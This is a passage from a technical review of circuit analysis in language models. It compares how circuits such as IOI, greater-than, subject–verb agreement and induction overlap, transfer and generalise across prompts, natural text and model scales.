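| The price of a watch ranges from 1732 dollars to 17… | A higher price, correctly | Keeps 88.9% |
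| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17… | A later year, correctly | Keeps 67.8% |
| The war "ended" in 1732 and "started" in 17… | A later year, wrongly | Keeps over 90% |
| The war lasted from 732 BC to 7… | A higher number, wrongly | Keeps over 90% |
| 1732 "is smaller than" 17… | 32 again, wrongly | Plays no part; the model uses other heads and MLP layers |

The results for the war and watch prompts are better evidence for a fixed circuit than the DoubleIO results. Hanna and colleagues kept the original connections, and the circuit came close to the model's performance without exceeding it. On the list-of-years prompts, the model used the whole original circuit plus MLP layer 7 and two more heads. Adding these raised the performance recovered from 67.8% to 90.3%. As with DoubleIO, the model still used the original components, but they did not fully describe what it was doing.

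A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour, whether or not the model's answers are correct. When the dates are reversed, as in "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. The circuit reproduces this mistake, so it still explains the model's behaviour. On DoubleIO, by contrast, the IOI circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which makes it a worse explanation of the model.

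These mistakes also help to narrow the verbal description of the circuit. When the dates are reversed, it is still true that the circuit raises the probability of numbers above the start year, but not that it finds a suitable end date. Neither description covers when the model will use the circuit. GPT-2 small doesn't use it after "1732 is smaller than 17", even though a greater-than operation would give a correct completion, and instead repeats the number it has just seen.

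The greater-than circuit seems to activate even when the prompt doesn't require a later year. Hanna and colleagues gave the model lists of random years from one century, in which any next year would be reasonable. After short lists, the model mostly predicted years later than the last one listed. The proportion of earlier years rose gradually to half as the lists grew to 20 entries. The greater-than circuit was responsible for this behaviour too. The model may therefore predict an increase by default after short lists, rather than working out from the wording that one is required.

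Hanna and colleagues describe these checks as mainly qualitative, and in every prompt a complete number is followed by the first digits of another. But the prompts are more varied than the two extensions of the IOI prompts, and the checks include failures that a test limited to correct answers would have missed.

The greater-than study also shows why finding the same heads on two sets of prompts is limited evidence of a shared mechanism. Two of the seven heads in its circuit, 5.5 and 6.9, also appear in the IOI circuit as induction heads. They help carry the start year to the MLP layers in the greater-than task, but help signal where a repeated name first appeared in the IOI task.

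## When two circuits count as the same mechanism

A shared list of heads is only one of at least four standards that researchers have used for calling two circuits the same:

- **Same heads:** both circuits contain the same components.
- **Same edges:** the same connections link those components.
- **Same signals:** the edges carry the same information.
- **Interchangeable function:** each circuit works on the other's prompts as well as on its own.

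Circuits with the same edges must have the same heads, but the reverse isn't true. The search on DoubleIO prompts, for instance, recovered all 26 IOI heads but added edges between them. Circuits with different edges may still be interchangeable if the model can compute an answer in several ways.

Researchers usually test whether two circuits are interchangeable by finding a circuit on one set of prompts and transferring it to another set, with everything outside the circuit ablated. This fixes only which edges stay active, and the model recomputes the information they carry for each prompt. Two circuits with identical edges therefore pass automatically, even if the edges carry different information on the two sets of prompts. Comparing that information requires a different experiment, such as swapping activations between prompts.

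### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. For edge sets $A$ and $B$, it divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, their union has 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 edges, so their Jaccard similarity is $J = 60/140 \approx 0.43$, even though each circuit shares 60% of its edges with the other. Differences in size also lower the score. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit gives $J = 0.5$.

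Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the model's edges, their expected overlap score is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the edges and 0.18 for circuits with 31%.

To compare two circuits, we also need to know how much circuits differ when nothing relevant has changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that the effect of a single edge varied widely from prompt to prompt. A circuit search averages these effects and applies a cutoff, so edges near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes. Resampling the prompts, paraphrasing them or changing the search settings often produced very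 different circuits.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* separates variation between samples, between templates and between the scores of single prompts. Some of the variation between samples comes from the search method. EAP-IG gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even if the activation barely moves during some of them. The paper's alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change in the activation $a$ during that step:

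$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

In a constructed example with two branches, patching one changes the output by 2/3 and patching the other changes it by 1. Integrated gradients scores the less important branch about 11% higher than the other, while CEAP ranks them correctly. Across four models, the circuits CEAP found from separate samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

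The variation between single prompts seems mostly harmless. On one prompt, the faithfulness ratio differed from its ideal value of 1 by 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and by about 80 with a larger one, but gaps that large occurred mainly on prompts where the model barely preferred one answer over the other. The variation between templates is harder to dismiss.

### Templates that trigger different circuits

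For subject–verb agreement, the same researchers found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Sampling noise can't explain the low overlap between groups, because it would have lowered the overlap within groups too.

The researchers conclude that models use redundant algorithms for a single task, and that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But many templates could share the same circuit, so the number of circuits could still be limited. The researchers' 15 pairs of agreement templates produced only two clearly separated groups, and new templates might fall into the same two.

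The templates also differ in whether the model must move information between positions to make the verb agree with its subject. After "The teachers the parent", the verb must agree with the last word, so the model already has the information at the position where it makes its prediction. Six of the 15 pairs end this way, with the noun that the verb must agree with. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the verb must agree with the second word, so heads have to carry the information forward. This difference could explain part of the split.

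The paper uses these two sentences to show how transfer can fail. The sentences' circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164, which gives a Jaccard similarity of $J = 0.13$. The table gives the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| What the researchers ran | "The senators like … and" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The sentence's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
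| The other sentence's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The "teachers" circuit largely worked on the "senators" sentence, but the "senators" circuit favoured the wrong verb forms on the "teachers" sentence. So when two circuits have low overlap, one may or may not work on the other's sentence, and we can't tell from a single pair how common either outcome is.

Overlap between templates can also be far above chance. In small models trained on code, the average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 for circuits with about 5% of the edges. On a task about closing quotation marks, models trained with most weights set to zero had less overlap (0.21 to 0.34) than ordinary models (0.37 to 0.38), although the researchers had hoped that this sparsity would push models towards one circuit per task.

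### The same head with different signals

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compare the signals that heads receive. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from one ordinary run of the model, without patching or counterfactual prompts:

1. Choose a head and two positions, one of which attends to the other.
2. Split the residual stream at one of these positions into the outputs of earlier components.
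3. Split each output along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the head to attend there.
5. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those signals.

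They applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and grouped the circuits by their Jaccard overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided cleanly by whether the opening clause named the recipient or the giver first, with no clear division by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits divided mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide sharply in either way. The groups generally became clearer as the comparison moved from components to edges to signals, so comparing only lists of heads would have missed some of the differences.

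Franco and colleagues chose a representative GPT-2 circuit for each name order and compared the signals entering name mover head 9.9. Between the two circuits, the signals affecting the head's queries pointed in opposing directions, and those affecting its keys were almost unrelated. When the recipient came second, four heads marked the recipient's name with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to". When the recipient came first, the model's descriptions were vaguer, such as a token that completes a structure. Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for the two name orders.

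However, a single mechanism could produce opposing signals. The position signal that Merullo and colleagues found steers head 9.9 away from the first or the second name depending on its sign, so one mechanism would send opposite inputs for the two name orders. Wang and colleagues also showed, by swapping S-inhibition outputs, that the name movers can use signals from either order.

The remaining argument for counting two mechanisms concerns how earlier heads produce the signal. Some of the evidence is descriptions written by language models, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive. In an automated check, the descriptions for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small fitted those signals' strongest examples reliably better than they fitted random text.

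Franco and colleagues also built IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, most of the same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages. Grouped by their signals, the circuits split first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages also had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with the syntactic distance between languages and at 0.88 with their genealogical distance. But four languages make only six pairs, and three of those pair English with a Romance language, so the correlations may show little more than that English differs from the other three.

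### Different edges with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten more tokens, and then the first five again, so the model should predict the target next. In four conditions, all the tokens in a prompt came from a single band, defined by how often a token occurs in the training data. A fifth condition drew from all four bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with fresh prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

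To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the edges found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one. If those edges are specialised, adding them should mainly improve accuracy in their own condition. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Model | $J$ within a band | $J$ between bands | Gain in own condition | Gain in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
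| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Word frequency affects which edges the search selects. In every model, searches from different frequency bands overlap slightly less than searches from the same band. But two searches within the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands. Edges that appeared only for rare words helped almost as much with common words, and only about 1% of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three searches.

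Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They suggest that the model has several interchangeable routes, so a search that removes one edge at a time has to keep one of them. Small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

The evidence for broad transfer is strong, but the evidence that no specialisation remains is weaker. Edges had a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in their own condition. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to measure.

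Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges that the common-word circuits use.

Another test replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time. This result comes from the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By that layer the stream probably encodes the answer itself, so the swap reveals little about how the model computed it.

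### Could the tests detect two mechanisms?

The conclusion would mean little if the tests always found good transfer, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query token, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

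Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing a group of attention heads impaired only copying, and removing a group of MLP layers impaired only the memorised answers. This confirmed, before the circuit search began, that the rules used different components.

The search then found clearly different circuits in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, and on average slightly reduced accuracy there. Transfer tests can therefore detect a clean split between heads and MLP layers. Two mechanisms that both consist of attention heads and share many of them would be harder to separate.

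### Keeping whole nodes or only chosen edges

Transfer results also depend on what stays active when researchers run a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the edges the search selected, while a node-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a search selects 3 of a head's 200 outgoing edges, the node-level test also keeps the other 197. Two circuits with different edges from the same heads are therefore identical in a node-level test.

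Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two tests on the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was 12–62% when they kept only those edges and 51–99% when they kept whole nodes. The difference grew from 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M to 85 in Pythia-1.4B.

These figures are for a shared core that leaves out much of each circuit. Under the edge-level test, the full circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of each model's accuracy, so the 85 points can't be used to correct published faithfulness scores. A node-level test suits a claim about heads, such as the one made for the original IOI circuit, but it can't show that two circuits use the same connections.

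### Many valid circuits for one behaviour

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible circuit, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In it, they found 85 subnetworks that gave the right answer on every validation input.

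They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. XOR has many equivalent descriptions, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". On average, 536 gate assignments fit a circuit's activations, which gave this one network 45,543 explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

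The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts don't mean that a network has thousands of separate mechanisms. A part of the network passes the test if it can produce the right outputs by itself, so a circuit with only one of two redundant routes passes, though it would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. XOR also has only four input combinations, so its outputs rule out few explanations. Language tasks provide more evidence, but language models have far more possible circuits.

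The paper points out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Any faithful circuit could serve for prediction, but an overlooked route could keep producing a behaviour that someone is trying to remove.

### Where the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because researchers changed different features of the prompts and compared different properties of the circuits.

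| Study | What changes | Comparison of circuits | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Template | Almost no overlap between two groups of agreement templates | One example, which worked in one direction |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order, wording, language | Shared heads with different signals | Not tested |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Token frequency | Slightly less overlap between bands than within them | Broad |
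| Rai and colleagues | Complexity, syntax or topic | Average overlap of 0.30 to 0.66 | Mixed |

Subject–verb agreement provides the closest comparison. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the sentence structure fixed and varied only word frequency. The circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the model, and edges specific to one band's circuit gave 94–99% as much benefit on the other bands as on their own. These results are compatible with near-zero overlap between circuits for templates that put the relevant noun in different places.

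Papers disagree over whether different edges are enough to show different mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance* infers redundant algorithms from low overlap, while Bayat Makou and colleagues require a transfer test first. Two results support the stricter requirement, because no single Jaccard threshold could classify both correctly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits with an average overlap of 0.37 transferred broadly. But Rai and colleagues found two variants of the entity-binding task in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct whose circuits overlapped more, at 0.46, yet did not transfer in either direction. In one direction, faithfulness fell from 93% to 39%.

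However, transfer across token frequencies doesn't establish transfer across templates. A transfer test also can't rule out the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues describe, in which the same components receive different signals.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would combine these methods on templates that already seem to trigger different circuits, such as the two groups of agreement templates or the two IOI name orders:

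1. Find several circuits for each template, using fresh prompts each time.
2. Run every circuit on every template, keeping only the selected edges at the selected token positions. Without separate positions, two circuits that use an edge in different places would look the same.
3. Compare the loss of faithfulness between templates with the loss between repeated searches on one template.
4. Swap signals that should play the same role in both templates, at a layer before the residual stream contains the answer.

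If the templates share a mechanism, circuits should transfer about as well between templates as between repeated searches, and swapped signals should have the effects expected from their roles. If the mechanisms are separate, transfer should fail as it did on the two-rule task. If circuits transfer well but the swaps fail, that would suggest the model uses the same connections to carry information in different forms.

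Rai and colleagues have come closest to running the transfer part of this experiment. They compared the losses between task variants with the variation from resampling, and in 86 of 136 pairs only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant. One-way transfer could mean that one variant needs everything the other does plus an extra step, or that two different mechanisms share some edges. In the first case, swapping signals should work for the shared steps, even where the whole circuit fails to transfer.

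## Whether heads do the same job in natural text

Moving a circuit from one template to another still compares two sets of designed prompts. Most of the text that a language model processes follows no template, and a claim about a head is more useful if it holds there too. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- **Same behaviour:** does a head that researchers named on templates act as its name suggests on other text?
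- **Complete description:** is that all the head does?
- **Effect on predictions:** does the model get worse at predicting ordinary text without the circuit?

A head might copy names wherever they occur but also copy many other words, and it might make little difference to the model's accuracy because other heads do the same copying.

### IOI heads outside the templates

Wang and colleagues' tests on repeated random tokens mainly address the first question, and most of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads they checked passed. The tests are a demanding check of an attention pattern because random tokens contain no grammar for a head to rely on, but random tokens are no more natural than templates.

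The same experiment suggests that some labels are too narrow. Most of the ordinary, backup and negative name movers also affected the logit of the next token in the repeat, and the negative ones lowered it. Few of those tokens would have been names, so these heads seem to copy or suppress words in general.

Head 0.10 failed the random-token test, which on its own would have led researchers to reject the label. But the head does attend back to repeated names in OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data. Elsewhere in that text, it attends strongly to the current token, a more usual behaviour that the IOI templates alone would not have shown.

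### One head across a broad sample of text

McDougall and colleagues tried to describe everything that head 10.7 does. In their account, this negative name mover performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict if that word has already appeared in the text.

The 5% of OpenWebText predictions that the head improved most account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, the suppressed word was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two earlier tokens that the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

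Extreme cases may not be typical, so they also tested the description on the whole text sample by deleting everything else the head does:

1. Split the head's output into one contribution from each earlier token.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and replace the others with averages.
3. From each remaining contribution, keep only the part that lowers that token's own logit.
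4. Measure how far the model's predictions move, and compare this with removing the head's direct effect entirely.

If $\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average KL divergence from the normal predictions when only copy suppression remains, and $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the average when nothing remains, then

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%.$$

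Other measures give quite different figures:

| What the researchers measured | Share of the head's effect recovered |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention based only on how strongly the model predicts each token | 25% |
| The same, after adding related words and fitting adjustments for each token | 61% |

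The net change in loss looks better than the absolute change because errors in opposite directions cancel. This matters for head 10.7, which makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. The last two rows, from a stricter test of why the head attends where it does, show that its attention also depends on information outside the proposed mechanism.

The main test is also fairly lenient. It recovered more than 50% of the effect for many other heads in the last three layers, although none scored as high as head 10.7. Copy suppression is therefore a good account of head 10.7's main role, but "76.9% explained" overstates how much of its behaviour is specific to that account.

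The result still shows that the original label was too narrow, because head 10.7's role in the IOI task is one instance of a more general operation. Among GPT-2 small's heads, 10.7 ranks first both for suppressing the answer on IOI prompts and for suppressing the next token in repeated random sequences.

### Removing induction heads on web text

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) directly tested whether a circuit of induction heads affects ordinary predictions by finding it on artificial sequences and then removing it while the model read real text. Each artificial sequence contained a random token A followed by a random token B, then some filler and A again. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if, at the second A, it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get if attention were spread evenly.

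Four heads qualified in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Setting these heads' outputs to zero lowered accuracy on the artificial sequences from 4.8% to 0%. Removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%, so on this test the chosen heads were only slightly more important than the random ones.

The contrast was much larger on OpenWebText. Xu selected positions where the correct next token had already appeared in the passage. Removing the four heads reduced accuracy there 7.5 times as much as removing random heads, and affected the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. For Pythia-410M, Xu reports only that the effect went in the same direction.

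Xu's evidence supports the claim that the heads found on artificial sequences help the model repeat words in real text. It doesn't establish Xu's stronger conclusion that they perform induction there, because the selected positions include any word that occurred earlier, even if a different word preceded it then. A ratio also doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost, and it depends on which random heads are used for comparison. When Xu repeated the random removal eight times for a larger set of OLMoE heads, accuracy on the artificial sequences ranged from 3.85% to 15.6%.

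These heads can also have other roles. Head 11.14 in Pythia-410M gives the first token of a text 287 times the attention that an even spread would. A label based on its strongest pattern would cover only this behaviour, but the head also passes the induction test at 124 times an even spread, and removing it alone cut accuracy on the artificial sequences by half.

### An agreement circuit on Wikipedia sentences

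Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) described a circuit of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject. Head 13.7 carries the subject's number to the last position, where the other eight neurons promote or suppress verb forms.

They found the circuit on a single template, with prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", and measured the model's preference as an agreement gap $G$, the log of the right verb form's probability divided by the wrong form's. They then ran two tests. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. Sufficiency is how far the gap moves towards the opposite preference when they insert activations from the same sentence with a singular subject made plural,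 or the reverse:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{average}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}.$$

On the original template, the gap was 3.48, and for the sentences with the other number it was −3.48. Averaging reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity was 78%. Swapping moved it from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to −3.48, so sufficiency was 83%.

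| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing after the subject | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| Original template plus an adverb | The guard near the doctors often | – | 42% |

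This is strong evidence that the circuit influences agreement beyond its template. But the rest of the model keeps running in both tests, so the results don't show that 18 neurons and a head could handle agreement alone.

The Wikipedia test also uses natural wording but stays close to the structure of the original template. All 80 sentence openings the researchers collected begin with "The" and then the subject, and about three quarters continue with "of". Even a small change in structure can matter. In the adverb test, with "often" before the verb, swapping the circuit's activations no longer reversed the model's preference. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last position may work only directly after a noun phrase.

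They also swapped activations between templates to test whether the circuit carries the same signal in both. Activations from either kind of relative clause moved the preference on the original template at least 95% of the way to the opposite grammatical number. Activations from sentences with nothing after the subject moved it only 53–59% of the way on the other three templates. A single trained direction in head 13.7's output accounts for nearly all of the head's effect on agreement, and changing the other 255 dimensions has little influence.

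### The same behaviour through different heads

A model can keep a behaviour during training while the heads that produce it change. Pythia-1B got 99.0% of agreement pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training (step 143,000). Between those steps, the main route moved from two heads in layer 15 to one in layer 13. The table gives the smaller of each head's necessity and sufficiency. The last column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject needed to reach 50% on both measures.

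| Training step | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 3.5% | 555 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

In ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M, the leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in six runs, and the set of the three most important heads changed in all ten. A list of heads therefore describes a model at one point in training, even if the model's behaviour on ordinary text hardly changes afterwards.

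Some circuits stay in the same heads as training continues. Xu examined a GPT-2-style model that its developer had trained on one web corpus and then on OpenWebText. The same five heads passed the induction test before and after the switch. This is a mild test of stability, because both corpora are English web text and the model was already well trained when the data changed.

### Replacing attention with programs

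A short program should be able to replace a head whose role is simple enough to state exactly. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had a language model write Python functions to reproduce them. Each function receives only the text and returns the attention weights. The researchers then ran the original model with a head's weights replaced by the function's output, but kept the head's own value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. The programs therefore describe only where a head reads from.

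Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average. On six question-answering benchmarks that were not used to write the programs, replacing up to 30–40% of heads did not significantly reduce accuracy.

Much of that success may come from heads that hardly matter. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token, which is easy to program and may have little effect on the output. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared replacing heads with programs to setting the same heads to zero. The two methods scored about equally well on the benchmarks until roughly half of the heads had been replaced or zeroed in GPT-2, and roughly a third in TinyLlama-1.1B. Within that range, the benchmarks give no reason to think that the programs captured anything useful.

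Perplexity is better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs raised perplexity less than zeroing did at every level tested. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, so an incorrect attention pattern can be far worse than none. The programs were also not very specific to their heads, since for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads the best match was a program written for another head.

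### Descriptions that fail on new data

A description of what a model component does can fit one dataset closely and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by reading the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences it seemed to respond to dated events, and in novels to people taking out objects such as a document or a business card.

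Neuron 221 was typical. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activations looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of cases for random directions and 80% for neurons, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic, and each dataset has different sentences there. Some patterns did hold across datasets. For 1.9% of neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more than chance would produce, but well below the 23–30% of pairs that had such a trend within a single dataset.

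Using varied text reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies how attention heads work with neurons that predict particular words, using examples from the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. Each set of examples came from at least two of the Pile's sources. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

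Simplifying a head can mislead in the same way as reading examples by eye. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman and colleagues) tests simplified heads inside small transformers. In a model trained on nested brackets, the researchers reduced the keys and queries of one head to four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, its predictions often differed from those of the original, which handled them almost perfectly, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original model.

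They found a similar gap in models trained on Java code when they simplified one head at a time. Simplifying a head that appeared to perform induction caused the largest losses. When the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages it was not trained on.

### Why simple operations may pass more easily

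Many of the better-supported descriptions concern a single operation, such as attending to the previous token or suppressing a repeated prediction. These probably hold in natural text more often than descriptions of circuits for tasks that need several operations in sequence, but none of these studies tests that directly.

One reason is that a composed task has more points of failure. If a task had five steps and each worked independently in 90% of passages, the whole sequence would work in only 59%. The IOI circuit could fail even if every head kept its usual behaviour, for instance because the S-inhibition heads attended to a different name. Frequency probably matters too. Almost any text has a previous token to attend to, and many texts repeat words, so training has constantly rewarded these operations in varied contexts.

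The experiments on code complicate this inference. The gaps between familiar and new data were larger for closing brackets and repeating earlier words than for spaces and language keywords. This fits the idea that tasks requiring precise use of context are more fragile. But induction, which repeats earlier words, is also one of the simplest known circuits, so an operation can be easy to describe and still depend on details the description omits.

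Passages that name two people and then require one of their names are much rarer than passages that repeat a word. Even if a circuit handled the rarer passages perfectly, removing it might barely change a model's average loss on web text. A small change would therefore not show that the circuit was an artefact of its templates. A fair test would first have to collect such passages, including ones where "and" doesn't join the names and "to" doesn't come just before the required name.

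## Whether circuits carry over to larger and differently trained models

The IOI circuit comes from a single training run of a model with 124 million parameters. Three things could carry over from it to another model:

- **The method:** patching and ablation still find a small share of components that control a behaviour.
- **The algorithm:** the other model performs the same steps.
- **The heads:** heads with the same numbers do the same jobs.

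There is no reason to expect head numbers to carry over between models that started from different random weights, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 6 and 9 along with their weights would leave the model's output unchanged. A broad claim like the title of *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) can therefore be true of the algorithms even if the heads that carry them out differ between models.

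### Finding components in larger models

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers four-option MMLU questions with a letter. They needed a large model because Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model did so 68% of the time.

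The researchers studied how the model turns a known answer into a letter, not how it knows the answer. They computed each component's direct contribution to the right letter's logit, relative to the average over the four letters. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers inserted these components' outputs from one question into a run on another, the model recovered most of its normal accuracy on the first question. Because this is a denoising test, it shows that the 45 components carry the answer near the output, but not that they form the whole circuit.

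The most informative heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call correct-letter heads, attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. They rely on earlier heads such as 24.18, which attends to the text of the right answer and brings information about it to the last position. Some other heads attend to all four letters about equally, and some attend mostly to one fixed letter whether or not it is correct.

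Nanda, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a forum post about the study, reported that nothing fundamental broke at this scale, but that the manual work took many months. Researchers have since used similar methods on openly available models:

- Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, traced how Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models choose "them" after "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". Their counterfactual replaces "sister" with "bike". They found three groups of heads, which track who is who, identify the pair, and select the pronoun.
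- Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads that select facts and rules in logical reasoning, in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The specialised heads made up about 3% of the total. Removing the circuits sharply lowered scores on two reasoning benchmarks but only slightly lowered them on MMLU.
- Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, ranked heads by patching on a pattern-completion task. In Llama-3.1-70B, zeroing the top 125 of 5,120 heads cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. Across 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the top eighth of heads cost 43 percentage points more than removing random ones.

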